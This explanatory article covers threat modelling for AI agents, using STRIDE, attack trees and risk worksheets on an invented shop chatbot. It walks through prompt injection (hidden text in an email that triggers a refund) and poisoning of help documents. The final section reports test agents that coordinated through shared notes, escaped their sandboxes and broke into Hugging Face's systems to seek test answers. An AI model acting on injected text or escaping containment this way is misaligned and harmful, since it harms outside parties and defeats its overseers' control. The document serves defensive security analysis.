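# Threat modelling for AI systems: prioritisation worksheets and classic security methods

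## What a threat model and a prioritisation worksheet are

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, how much each possibility matters and what to do about it. Engineers prefer to do it while the system is still being designed, when changes are easier to make. They record the results in a threat model, a written account of the system, the threats to it and its owners' planned responses. The practice comes from software security, where staff at Microsoft did much of the formative work between about 1999 and 2012, and teams that build AI systems have since adopted it. Some of these teams also use a prioritisation worksheet, a form with one row per threat and fixed columns for ratings. A formula or lookup table combines the ratings into a score or rank for each threat.

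### The four questions

Most modern methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who once worked at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks people to keep the exact wording because paraphrases tend to narrow what counts as an answer.

1. "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram, a drawing of the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. Dashed lines on it mark trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it pulls a team into analysing the whole system, including old parts that are expensive to change.
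2. "What can go wrong?" The answer is a list of threats. The plain wording lets people who know no security jargon add to it.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a threat (make it harder to carry out or less harmful), eliminate it by removing the feature, transfer it to someone else such as an insurer, or accept it. A decision to do nothing, with the reason written down, is a proper answer.
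4. "Did we do a good job?" At first this meant mechanical checks, such as whether the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Over a longer period it can mean checking whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before.

People disagree most about the fourth question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, asks only for a "good enough" job. Shostack accepts that this suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run, because "good enough" is hard to define. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) leaves the question out of its sessions on the grounds that software teams already review their own work. That is reasonable for a short team meeting, but it seems a mistake for a team that ranks its threats by score, because the fourth question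 is where someone would ask whether the scores were any good.

### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact and risk

A threat is a way a system could cause harm, whether through an attacker's actions or the system's own behaviour. Some security communities use the word to mean the attacker instead, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the fullest definitions of the other terms.

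Suppose an office keeps a laptop full of customer records in a room with a broken lock. The threat is that someone steals the records. The broken lock is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets the threat happen. Impact is the size of the harm if the records are stolen, which could include angry customers, a fine and the cost of putting things right.

NIST bases likelihood on two estimates, the chance that an event starts and the chance that it then does harm. For the laptop, these are the chance that a thief tries the door and the chance that the thief leaves with readable records, which encryption would lower. For attacks, raters consider the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target; for accidents, they consider past frequency. NIST warns that the result is a score an assessor assigns from evidence and judgement, and that it has no strict statistical meaning. Attackers also react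 to defences, so a likelihood rating can become outdated as soon as somebody acts on it. For example, the thief may try the window once the lock is mended.

Risk combines likelihood with impact, commonly by multiplying them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that multiplication fails for AI systems at very large scale, because a fault that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day, yet its low likelihood lowers its score. The paper proposes setting priority by impact and using likelihood to help decide the kind of response. Part of the problem is that one in a million is a chance per interaction, whereas NIST wants likelihood over a stated period, such as the next year. Over a year, Microsoft is certain to see that fault, while a firm that answers a thousand emails a day would see it about once in three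 years. If a worksheet names no period, one rater may therefore estimate the chance per interaction and another the chance per year. Microsoft's other point still holds, that a low likelihood is a poor reason to stop thinking about a catastrophe.

### Finding threats and ranking them

Most threat-modelling tools are better suited to either finding threats or ranking them. STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, is for finding them, so it mainly helps with the second of the four questions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* treats finding and ranking as separate steps. A team first checks each part of its diagram for the six kinds of threat and records what it finds, then rates the severity of each threat to decide what to fix first. DREAD, an older scheme, is for ranking and rates each threat on five factors. Shostack + Associates place it under the third question,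 as a way to put the answers in order. With less confidence, they also place CVSS there, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for known software flaws. The security non-profit OWASP plans to sort the whole collection of techniques in its *Threat Modeling Project* by the question each one answers.

A worksheet mainly helps with the third question. It covers only threats that someone has already thought of, so if the worst threat to a system is missing from the list, raters won't discover it by filling in the worksheet, however many there are and however careful they are. Methods for finding threats, such as STRIDE, don't rank them. Applied to a diagram of any size, STRIDE produces far more threats than a team can deal with, in no particular order. A team can therefore often use a finding method to list threats and then a worksheet to rank them.

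Some methods both identify threats and rank them. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, compared nine established methods and rated three as having full built-in ranking: PASTA, a seven-stage process that ends with an analysis of risk and impact; OCTAVE, which starts from an organisation's most important information; and Trike, which is based on an explicit statement of how much risk is acceptable. Beyer rated five others as having partial ranking and STRIDE as having none. Beyer made the comparison to argue for a new method, which gets full marks in every column, but the rating of STRIDE agrees with how Microsoft and Shostack + Associates use it. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) adds ranking to STRIDE. Users map the data flows, list threats at each trust boundary, draw attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps) and then use calculated risk scores to choose fixes.

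Practitioners disagree about whether ranking is part of threat modelling. Microsoft includes it in the definition. Shostack + Associates treat likelihood and impact as part of risk management, a related job that other staff often do, and say a team can often agree on a fix without a formal rating. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* goes further and criticises AI guidance whose writers tell readers to estimate the likelihood of an attack when those readers may know no more than the writers do. This is a serious objection to worksheets, because a blank cell can lead people to enter a number they have no grounds for. Still, a team with forty threats and time for five fixes will rank them somehow, and a worksheet at least records the reasons where others can dispute them.

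### A blank worksheet

A simple worksheet looks like this before anyone fills it in:

| No. | Threat | Who or what causes it | Likelihood in the next year (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Score | Severity band | Reason for the ratings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | | | | |
| 2 | | | | | | | | |

The rater works from left to right. The two ratings use an ordinal scale, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A rule fixed in advance turns them into the score, which falls into a severity band, a named range such as Medium or High. Whoever decides what to do fills in the last column.

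NIST's form for attacks has thirteen columns, including separate ones for the attacker's capability, intent and choice of target, and for the two likelihood estimates described above, which the rater then combines. In an early column, the rater records how relevant the threat is to the organisation, and leaves the rest of the row empty if it isn't relevant enough. The final entry, the level of risk, comes from a lookup table. For instance, a threat of very low likelihood and very high impact gets a Low risk rating, which is the kind of result that worries Microsoft. A second form, with eleven columns, covers accidents and errors. Neither form has a column for the response, which NIST treats as a later step, or for reasons, although NIST advises organisations to require a rationale for each rating.

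NIST cautions that such assessments are often not precise. Grouping scores into bands makes this worse near the bands' edges. NIST gives 78, 82 and 83 as examples of scores so similar that a team needs some further way to choose among them, yet on its scale 78 is Moderate while 82 and 83 are High. A team that reads only the bands would see a clear difference between nearly equal scores.

### Reliability and validity

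A finished ranking can lack reliability or validity. Suppose two inspectors use the same checklist on a house to tell the buyer which repairs to make first. The checklist rates each defect by how much of the house it affects, so both inspectors put the peeling paint at the top and the small gas leak behind the boiler at the bottom. Their ranking is perfectly reliable, since different raters reached the same result, but it has very poor validity because the most important defect came last.

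Now suppose the inspectors had disagreed, one putting the paint first and the other the gas leak. At most one can be right, and a buyer who hired only one inspector could not tell whether that one was. Likewise, nobody can trust a worksheet's ranking unless different raters reliably reach it. Reliability is not enough, though, because a badly chosen column can lead every rater to the same mistake.

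NIST divides reliability into reproducibility and repeatability. An assessment is reproducible if different experts get the same results from the same data, and repeatable if an organisation can redo it later in a way that allows comparison with the first. Reproducibility is fairly easy to test by giving several people the same threats and comparing their answers, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) did with AIVSS, a worksheet that adds factors for AI agents to a CVSS score. Validity is much harder to test because it takes outside evidence of which threats mattered, such as attacks that happened or faults that testers exploited, and this evidence does not yet exist for a system that has not been built.

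### A shop's customer-service agent

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. NIST (2025) describes this as a loop in which ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies, and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

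Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter using a model to score job applications, one of which is a CV with hidden text instructing the model to approve it. David C explains that this works because the model only predicts the next token and has no inherent way to separate instructions from data. Poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data that a model is trained on or looks up. NIST uses the term only for attacks on training and classes tampering with looked-up documents separately, but the wider sense is more useful for an agent that depends on a library of documents.

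Take an invented online shop that uses such an agent to answer its customers. The agent reads their emails, consults help documents, looks up orders, writes replies and can refund up to $200 at a time without asking anyone. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* has four kinds of component besides the trust boundary: processes, data stores, external entities (the outside parties) and the data flows that connect them. The shop's diagram would hold these parts:

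| Part | Kind | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Outside party | Send emails; receive replies and refunds |
| Suppliers | Outside party | Send product manuals for the help library |
| Model provider | Outside party | Runs the language model on its own computers |
| Agent program | Process | Assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model chooses |
| Refund service | Process | Pays customers back; its code rejects any single refund above $200 |
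| Help library | Data store | Holds pages by the shop's staff and the suppliers' manuals |
| Order database | Data store | Holds names, addresses, purchases and past refunds |

When an email arrives, the agent program places it below the shop's standing instructions in a prompt, the text that the program sends to the model. The model may output a request for the customer's order. The program then fetches the order, adds it to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may next output a request for a passage from the help library, and then one for a refund, before it writes the reply. If the customer wants more than $200, the agent passes the case to an employee. Otherwise, no employee looks at any of these steps.

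Four trust boundaries cross the diagram. The first lies between the public and the shop, because anyone with an email address can send text to the agent. The second separates the suppliers from the help library, whose other pages come from the shop's own staff. The third lies between the shop and the model provider, because the shop sends every prompt, including any order details in it, to the provider over the internet. The fourth lies between the agent program and the two parts that hold records and money, the order database and the refund service.

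The standing instructions, the stranger's email and the supplier's manual all reach the model as one run of text. David C points out that the model enforces no division within that text, so no boundary can be drawn inside the prompt. This makes the fourth boundary more important. An instruction to refund no more than $200 would just be more text in the prompt, whereas the refund service applies its limit in ordinary code, whatever the model has read.

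## Listing threats with STRIDE, attack trees and PASTA

Once the shop's staff have drawn their diagram, they can ask what could go wrong with the agent. The simplest approach is to brainstorm attacks. Microsoft's teams used to do this. In *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, Shostack recalls that they had trouble knowing when to stop, because nobody had told them how many threats to look for. His colleague Larry Osterman added that developers tend to think about what customers need, and that not everyone can switch to thinking like an attacker. The classic methods give such people a procedure to follow.

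### STRIDE

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, which Kohnfelder and Garg set out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999). According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read this internal memo for more than a decade. Each kind of threat breaks a property that a secure system should have. The first three columns below follow Shostack's *stride chart* (2007), and the last applies them to the shop.

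| Threat | Property it breaks | What happens | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone pretends to be someone or something else | A stranger writes in as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code | A thief changes the delivery address on an order |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies having done something | A customer denies having received a refund |
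| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone sees information they have no right to see | One customer sees another's order |
| Denial of service | Availability | Users get poor service or none | A flood of emails swamps the agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains powers they should not have | A customer gains an employee's access to the order database |

Repudiation confuses people most. The threat is that the shop has no records to show whether the customer's denial is true.

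Besides the six categories, Kohnfelder and Garg name dangers that software can only partly prevent, such as a dishonest administrator or a thief with physical access to the machine. Product teams were to write down which of these they had not addressed, and why.

One of two common ways to apply the six categories to a diagram is STRIDE per element, in which a team takes one part at a time and considers only the categories that usually affect that kind of part. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack traces these pairings of parts and categories to two colleagues' unpublished analysis of past security flaws. The pairings cover the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and he suggests that other organisations might extend or replace them.

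The pairings below are the ones Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen taught their students in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, plus Shostack's addition of repudiation for data stores that serve as logs. The shop's order database serves as a log because it records past refunds.

| Kind of part | Categories to consider | Number in the shop's diagram | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
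| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 2 | 12 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; repudiation for logs | 2 | 7 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 | 27 |

The nine data flows are the customers' emails, the replies, the refunds, the suppliers' manuals, the prompts to the model provider, the outputs that come back, the order records and help passages that the agent program looks up, and its requests to the refund service. This small system therefore gives 52 pairs to check, and each pair may yield no threats or several. Three of them yield threats that are worth following through the rest of the analysis:

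- **Threat A: someone poses as a customer.** This comes from pairing customers with spoofing. A stranger writes from a new address, quotes a real customer's order number and asks for a refund to a different card. The agent has only the email to go on.
- **Threat B: one customer's records are shown to another.** This comes from pairing the flow of order records with information disclosure. The agent program can read every order because it has to serve every customer. If the model outputs the wrong order number, the program fetches that order anyway, and the details may end up in the reply. No attacker is necessary, since two customers with the same name could be enough.
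- **Threat C: a flood of long requests runs up cost.** This comes from pairing the agent program with denial of service. Suppose the model provider charges by the amount of text. Someone who sends thousands of very long emails then makes the shop pay for each one, even if other customers still get their answers. The fit with the category is loose, but Kohnfelder and Garg put the unwanted use of any resource here, including printer paper.

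With STRIDE per interaction, a team considers what could go wrong between pairs of parts that communicate, such as the agent program and the order database. This takes a larger reference table. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) notes that the documentation recommends this variant more for experts.

Threat B shows why someone might prefer it. A team that looks at the order database alone may decide it is safe, since only the agent program and a few employees can read it. The agent program also looks safe alone, because it is meant to look up orders. The team sees the danger when it considers the two together with a stranger's email.

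*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports this blind spot in software engineering students at Purdue University. Students who learned only STRIDE tended to focus on single components and discount threats to the whole system. A later class, which also had a lecture on how parts of a system affect each other, addressed both component and system threats. However, that class also had a new modelling tool and had to give fuller reasons in its assignment, so the lecture may explain only part of the difference.

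STRIDE produces an unranked list of threats, each with a category, and Microsoft later added DREAD to rank them. A threat's category doesn't indicate its importance, since an information disclosure could be a leaked order number or the whole customer database.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards to the ways of achieving it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. That goal goes at the top, with four methods below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. The goal is an OR node because any one of these methods is enough. Overhearing the combination is an AND node because the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers. The analyst keeps splitting each method until the steps are simple enough to judge one by one.

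The analyst then gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. With costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child, because a sensible attacker picks the cheapest option. An AND node takes the sum of its children, because the attacker has to pay for every step. Here is a small tree for threat B, with imaginary costs to the attacker:

- See another customer's order details (OR): **$25**
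  - Pose as the customer (AND): $25
    - Find out the customer's name and an order number: $20
    - Write an email that the agent accepts as the customer's: $5
  - Bribe an employee who can read the order database: $2,000
  - Break into the order database (AND): $1,200
    - Steal an employee's password: $200
    - Get past the second login check: $1,000

The cheapest attack is to pose as the customer, which is threat A. Suppose the shop now lets the agent discuss an order only with someone logged in to the customer's account, which raises the cost of the second step from $5 to $1,500. Posing as the customer would then cost $1,520, but the value at the top would rise only to $1,200, because breaking into the database would now be the cheapest attack. In Schneier's safe example, likewise, paying the owner's employee more might raise the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the thief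 could still hire thugs for $60,000.

Probabilities need different rules. Schneier lists the chance of success among the values that a tree can hold, and ordinary probability gives the arithmetic. For an AND node, multiply the chance that the first step works by the chance that the next one works after it. If a stranger has a 0.5 chance of finding the order details and then a 0.8 chance of fooling the agent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For an OR node, the rule depends on the attacker. One who can try only once will choose the option with the highest chance. One who can try everything succeeds unless every option fails, so if the options are independent the chance is

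1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

If the bribe has a 0.05 chance and the break-in 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.49. An analyst who doesn't say which attacker they mean could write either 0.4 or 0.49 at the top of the same tree.

An attack tree ranks the ways to reach one goal by cost, chance of success or whatever else the analyst has estimated. When Schneier drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, he concluded that the length of the encryption key hardly mattered, because recording someone's keystrokes was so much easier than breaking the encryption. But the shop can't use the tree for threat B to compare B with C, because it includes no estimate of the harm. Beyer credits attack trees with partial ranking, and points out that an analyst must identify the goal before drawing one. The tree above also leaves out the accidental form of threat B, in which nobody is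 trying to see anyone's order.

### PASTA and LINDDUN

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, covers threat modelling from business aims to ranked risks. Beyer lists its seven stages, and the right-hand column shows what each might involve for the shop.

| Stage | Work for the shop's staff |
|---|---|
| 1. Define business objectives | Agree that the agent should answer quickly and keep customers' trust |
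| 2. Define the technical scope | List the software, suppliers and outside services involved |
| 3. Decompose the application | Draw the data flow diagram |
| 4. Analyse threats | List threats A, B, C and others |
| 5. Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Notice that the agent program can read every order |
| 6. Model attacks | Draw the attack tree for threat B |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Estimate what each threat could cost the business and rank them |

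The staff can reuse their work from STRIDE and the attack tree in stages 3 to 6. PASTA mainly adds steps at the beginning and end, where the staff decide what the business cares about and then judge the threats by those priorities. The ranking depends on the same estimates of likelihood and impact as a worksheet. Beyer also calls PASTA heavyweight and says it takes a lot of expertise. A shop this size would probably do better to borrow the first and last stages than to run all seven.

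LINDDUN is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Its seven categories are linkability (someone can connect two records about the same person), identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability (someone can tell that a record exists), disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. It produces a list of privacy threats and, according to Beyer, partly ranks them.

Non-repudiation is a goal in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN. The shop wants complete records so that a customer can't falsely deny receiving a refund, but a customer who bought something embarrassing might prefer that nobody could prove the purchase. Using LINDDUN, the staff would also find that customers may not know the shop passes their emails to a model provider. This threat, called unawareness, is easy to miss with STRIDE and can exist without an attacker or a fault.

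### A published example from the UK government

The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, dated March 2026, is a good example of a finished STRIDE analysis. It concerns a fictional Department of Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Technologies, which wants an online service for awarding grants to small companies. The service itself contains no AI. Applicants log in and apply, reviewers assess the applications, and staff approve and pay the grants.

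The analysts place 14 numbered threat events on a diagram of the service and give each a STRIDE category. Information disclosure and denial of service have three each, and the other four categories have two each. The events then go into a risk register, of which these are two rows in shortened form:

| ID | Threat event | STRIDE type | Vulnerability | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A member of staff denies having authorised a grant | Repudiation | Weak protection of log files | Limit access to the logs and watch for unauthorised changes |
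| 10 | A malicious user changes the bank account that will receive a grant | Tampering | Weak access controls on sensitive files, folders or variables | Stop unauthorised users changing environment variables |

The mitigation for event 10 is to protect environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the computer it runs on. This is odd, because it would not stop a thief who has logged in as an applicant from entering a new account number. A separate table of 11 proposed controls includes a more direct control, which makes applicants request such changes through staff, who check them by hand.

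That table also gives the effort each control would take, from several days to several months. Changing how applicants update their bank details is in the lowest band. But neither table rates the likelihood or impact of the threats. A reader can learn which fixes take little effort, but not whether a stolen grant matters more than an overloaded login system. The department's staff would have to add those ratings before using the register as a worksheet.

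### How complete and accurate the lists are

Researchers usually judge a list of threats by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed threats that are correct. Recall is the share of the real threats that the list includes:

precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + missed)

Scandariato and colleagues measured both for STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper system from about 50 pages of documentation. They used a catalogue of threat trees, which break each STRIDE category into more specific threats. Two researchers marked the results independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

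Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36, so most of the threats the students listed were correct, but they missed almost two thirds of the total. Nine teams found between 13% and 63% of the threats, and the tenth found 96%. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Identifying a correct threat took about 33 minutes on average, not counting the time spent writing it up.

A third class, of 16 students in four teams, analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Precision was again much higher than recall, at 0.76 against 0.31, although so few teams can't prove much. Students in the earlier classes had rated STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. That is worrying for anyone who plans to rank the results, because a short list of sensible threats looks complete even when many are missing.

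The recall figure measures only how much of the catalogue the students used. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue and a team had left it out. They accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry there, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. The figures therefore can't show how much a perfect user of STRIDE would still miss.

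Two further experiments compared the ways of applying STRIDE. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato gave 110 master's students a home-monitoring system to analyse, some per element and others per interaction. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs, and report the averages from both:

| | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
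|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or speed, and the small differences were in opposite directions. The 2018 experiment found a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure. Their test of whether the two variants were equivalent was inconclusive, and with 22 teams they could easily have missed a moderate difference. On this evidence, a team might as well choose the variant it finds easier to use.

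The lower precision in 2022 may reflect the teams and the marking rather than a change in STRIDE's accuracy. The teams were smaller and had about half as much time, and most of the students were new to the subject. The marking was also strict, and an entry with no description or no stated assumption counted as wrong even if it named the right part and category. One team had 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones, and the researchers concluded that it had not understood the task. Precision figures from different studies of STRIDE are therefore hard to compare unless the markers used the same rules.

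All these studies count every threat equally, but missing 60 trivial threats would matter much less than missing one that could close the business. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compares STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first works out which assets are valuable and then follows whole scenarios through the diagram. According to a preprint of the study, 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations took part, and in each organisation two teams analysed the same system by different methods. Both methods produced equally many threats in the same time, but the eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones. Four teams are too few to settle the matter, since one good analyst could change the result. Still, it makes sense that people find more of the important threats if they have first discussed what is important.

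There is less evidence about the other methods. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. Misuse cases are short stories about how someone could abuse a feature. Nobody checked whether the threats were correct, so the longer lists may have contained more mistakes.

It is also unclear how much the results depend on who does the analysis. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes planned experiments on whether gender, nationality and educational background affect them. Half the student participants would look for threats, and the other half would rank a list of threats the researchers gave them. Everyone would work from the same diagram, which removes one source of variation in the earlier experiments. The paper reports no results.

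### Lists that language models draft

If people miss threats because there are too many pairs to check, a language model seems an obvious way to help, since it can write something about all 52 of the shop's pairs in minutes. It is harder to tell whether what it writes is any good, and researchers have measured this in quite different ways.

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model and public data on recent vulnerabilities and attacks to draft threats by STRIDE category. He compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 published case studies. The tool's threats were easier to read and, according to a program that scores text similarity, similar in meaning to the experts'. The tool also matched 85.4% of its threats to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques attackers have used in real intrusions.

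None of this measures the precision of the tool's lists. "A stranger can read the order database" and "a stranger can read the help library" are similar sentences, but in the shop only the first describes a serious leak. A generated threat that resembles nothing on the experts' list could be an error or something the experts overlooked, and a similarity score doesn't show which. A false threat can also be easy to read, although readability does help a small firm without security staff.

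In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system, built at Amazon Web Services, that starts from an application's source code. A language model first summarises the application's services, logins and data flows. It then writes threats in a fixed format covering who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do and what harm follows. Ordinary code checks that each threat refers to components in the summary. The model next draws an attack tree for each threat. A separate text-matching program links the tree's steps to catalogues such as ATT&CK, and the model then suggests mitigations. Experts can correct the work at three points.

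Across seven applications, the system produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the results on 16 criteria, and a further check could only lower the scores. Threats, attack trees and mitigations scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but the panel judged only 29% of the links to catalogued techniques defensible. Grofsky's 85.4% therefore looks less impressive, because it reflects whether the tool matched a threat to a technique, not whether the match was correct.

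The low figure came mostly from the text-matching program. When Leo and colleagues gave the same language model the whole job in a single prompt, 63% of its links were defensible. The individual items it produced were also as good as the full system's, or better, though the full system covered more and had a more uniform structure. One careful prompt may therefore be a reasonable way for a small organisation to get a first draft.

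Leo and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to mark leniently, favour their own kind of output and agree only moderately with human markers. They designed the panel to counter this, and they say that experts must review the output before anyone relies on it. But even a perfect panel that marks only the listed threats can't show whether any are missing, and missing threats was what Scandariato's students did worst on. Testing for this would mean giving a model the same newspaper system as the students and counting the threats it missed, preferably against a list that goes beyond the STRIDE catalogue.

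## Adding the threats that are particular to AI

Microsoft staff devised STRIDE in 1999 for ordinary software. Such software stores or displays an email without following instructions in it, and usually gives the same output for the same input. Its behaviour comes from code that programmers wrote, and security teams worry mostly about people who attack it. An AI agent fits all four assumptions poorly, so a team can work through STRIDE's six categories carefully and still overlook a threat because nothing in the procedure prompts them to look for it.

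### Data that acts as an instruction

Under STRIDE per element, the shop's staff check the flow of customers' emails for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Suppose a customer writes to complain about a broken kettle and adds, in white text at the bottom, that an employee has approved a $200 refund and the agent should now issue it. The staff would find nothing wrong under any of the three headings, because the email arrives exactly as the customer wrote it, nobody has read it on the way, and the service is still running.

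- **Threat D: instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund.** The model follows the hidden text and outputs a refund request. The agent program passes the request on, and the refund service pays because the amount is within its limit.

The sender may be a real customer writing from their own address. A better login would therefore stop threat A, in which a stranger poses as a customer, but not threat D.

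The staff get another chance to find threat D when they check the agent program for elevation of privilege, because the customer has gained the power to approve refunds. The category fits the attack quite well, but the attack is hard to think of because, in ordinary software, people tend to associate the category with a stranger who has an administrator's account.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) tested a similar system, a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and included customers' emails in its prompt. The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. The most successful technique, at 90%, split the hidden instruction into fragments spread across a harmless-looking email. Stripping the formatting code from retrieved documents and putting tags around each email to label it as an email cut the overall success rate to 15%.

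These figures are approximate. The results include rates of 85% and 15%, but each technique had 30 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives either rate. The researchers also counted any answer outside the chatbot's job as a success, so the test doesn't show how often a hidden instruction would move money. It does suggest that labelling helps but doesn't solve the problem.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

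If the refund service rejects a request for $201 today, the staff can expect it to reject the same request tomorrow. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same email may lead to a refund one time and a refusal the next.

Suppose the hidden instruction in threat D works one time in 20, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it three times has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who sends it 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one refund. A short test can therefore make a threat look fixed when an attacker who keeps trying would probably still succeed.

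Users of STRIDE-AI mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flow diagram for this reason. The shop could use that label wherever a safeguard depends on the model's output, such as a prompt instruction to refund only damaged goods. The $200 limit would not need the label.

### Training data and looked-up documents

The shop's diagram shows the running system but not the text the provider trained the model on, perhaps years earlier. Anyone who planted material in that text could affect the agent's replies today. The shop can't inspect the text or repeat the training, but it can add the training data to the diagram, ask the provider how it screens the data, and limit the damage a badly behaved model could do.

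The help library is closer to home, and the staff control what goes into it.

- **Threat E: false text is planted in the help documents.** This comes from pairing the flow of suppliers' manuals with tampering. Someone gets into a supplier's account and changes a manual so that it gives a fraudster's telephone number for warranty claims. The agent looks up the passage and passes the number on to every customer who asks.

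Here the staff can use STRIDE to find the right part of the diagram, but the usual defence against tampering, checking that the file hasn't changed since the supplier sent it, wouldn't catch the false text because it was already there when the file was sent. Someone has to check whether the manual is true, or at least whether a telephone number in it matches one the shop already has.

Threat E also differs from threat D because the planted text needn't contain an instruction. Even a model that never followed instructions in its data would repeat a false telephone number. Planted text also lasts longer. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the list discussed below, notes that an injection stored in a document library affects every later interaction that draws on it, whereas an ordinary injection ends with the session.

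### Harm without an outside attacker

Threat B, in which the agent shows one customer's order to another, can happen by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a far more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes (isolated computers) that had no internet access but shared a service for installing software packages. Agents on separate tasks used this service to leave notes for one another and then to reach the internet. Without direction from any human, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

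OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to agents that rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

If OpenAI's staff had drawn up a STRIDE table for the test environment beforehand, it might have looked like this:

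| Part of the system | Likely entry in the table | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Tampering: an intruder plants a harmful package | Agents stored notes for one another |
| Sandbox | Elevation of privilege: code inside gains wider access | Agents reached the internet and OpenAI's internal systems |
| Connection between two agents | None, because the diagram would show no data flow there | Agents shared methods and divided up the work |
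| Hugging Face's servers | None, because they were not part of the system | Agents broke in and took data |

The table would have covered the way out of the sandbox, because people build sandboxes expecting the code inside to misbehave, and OpenAI had tested this one. But it would have had no row for an outside company as the victim, or for the contact between agents, since STRIDE users examine only the data flows they have drawn. It would also have given the staff little reason to treat the escape route as urgent, because no hostile person was inside the sandbox to use it.

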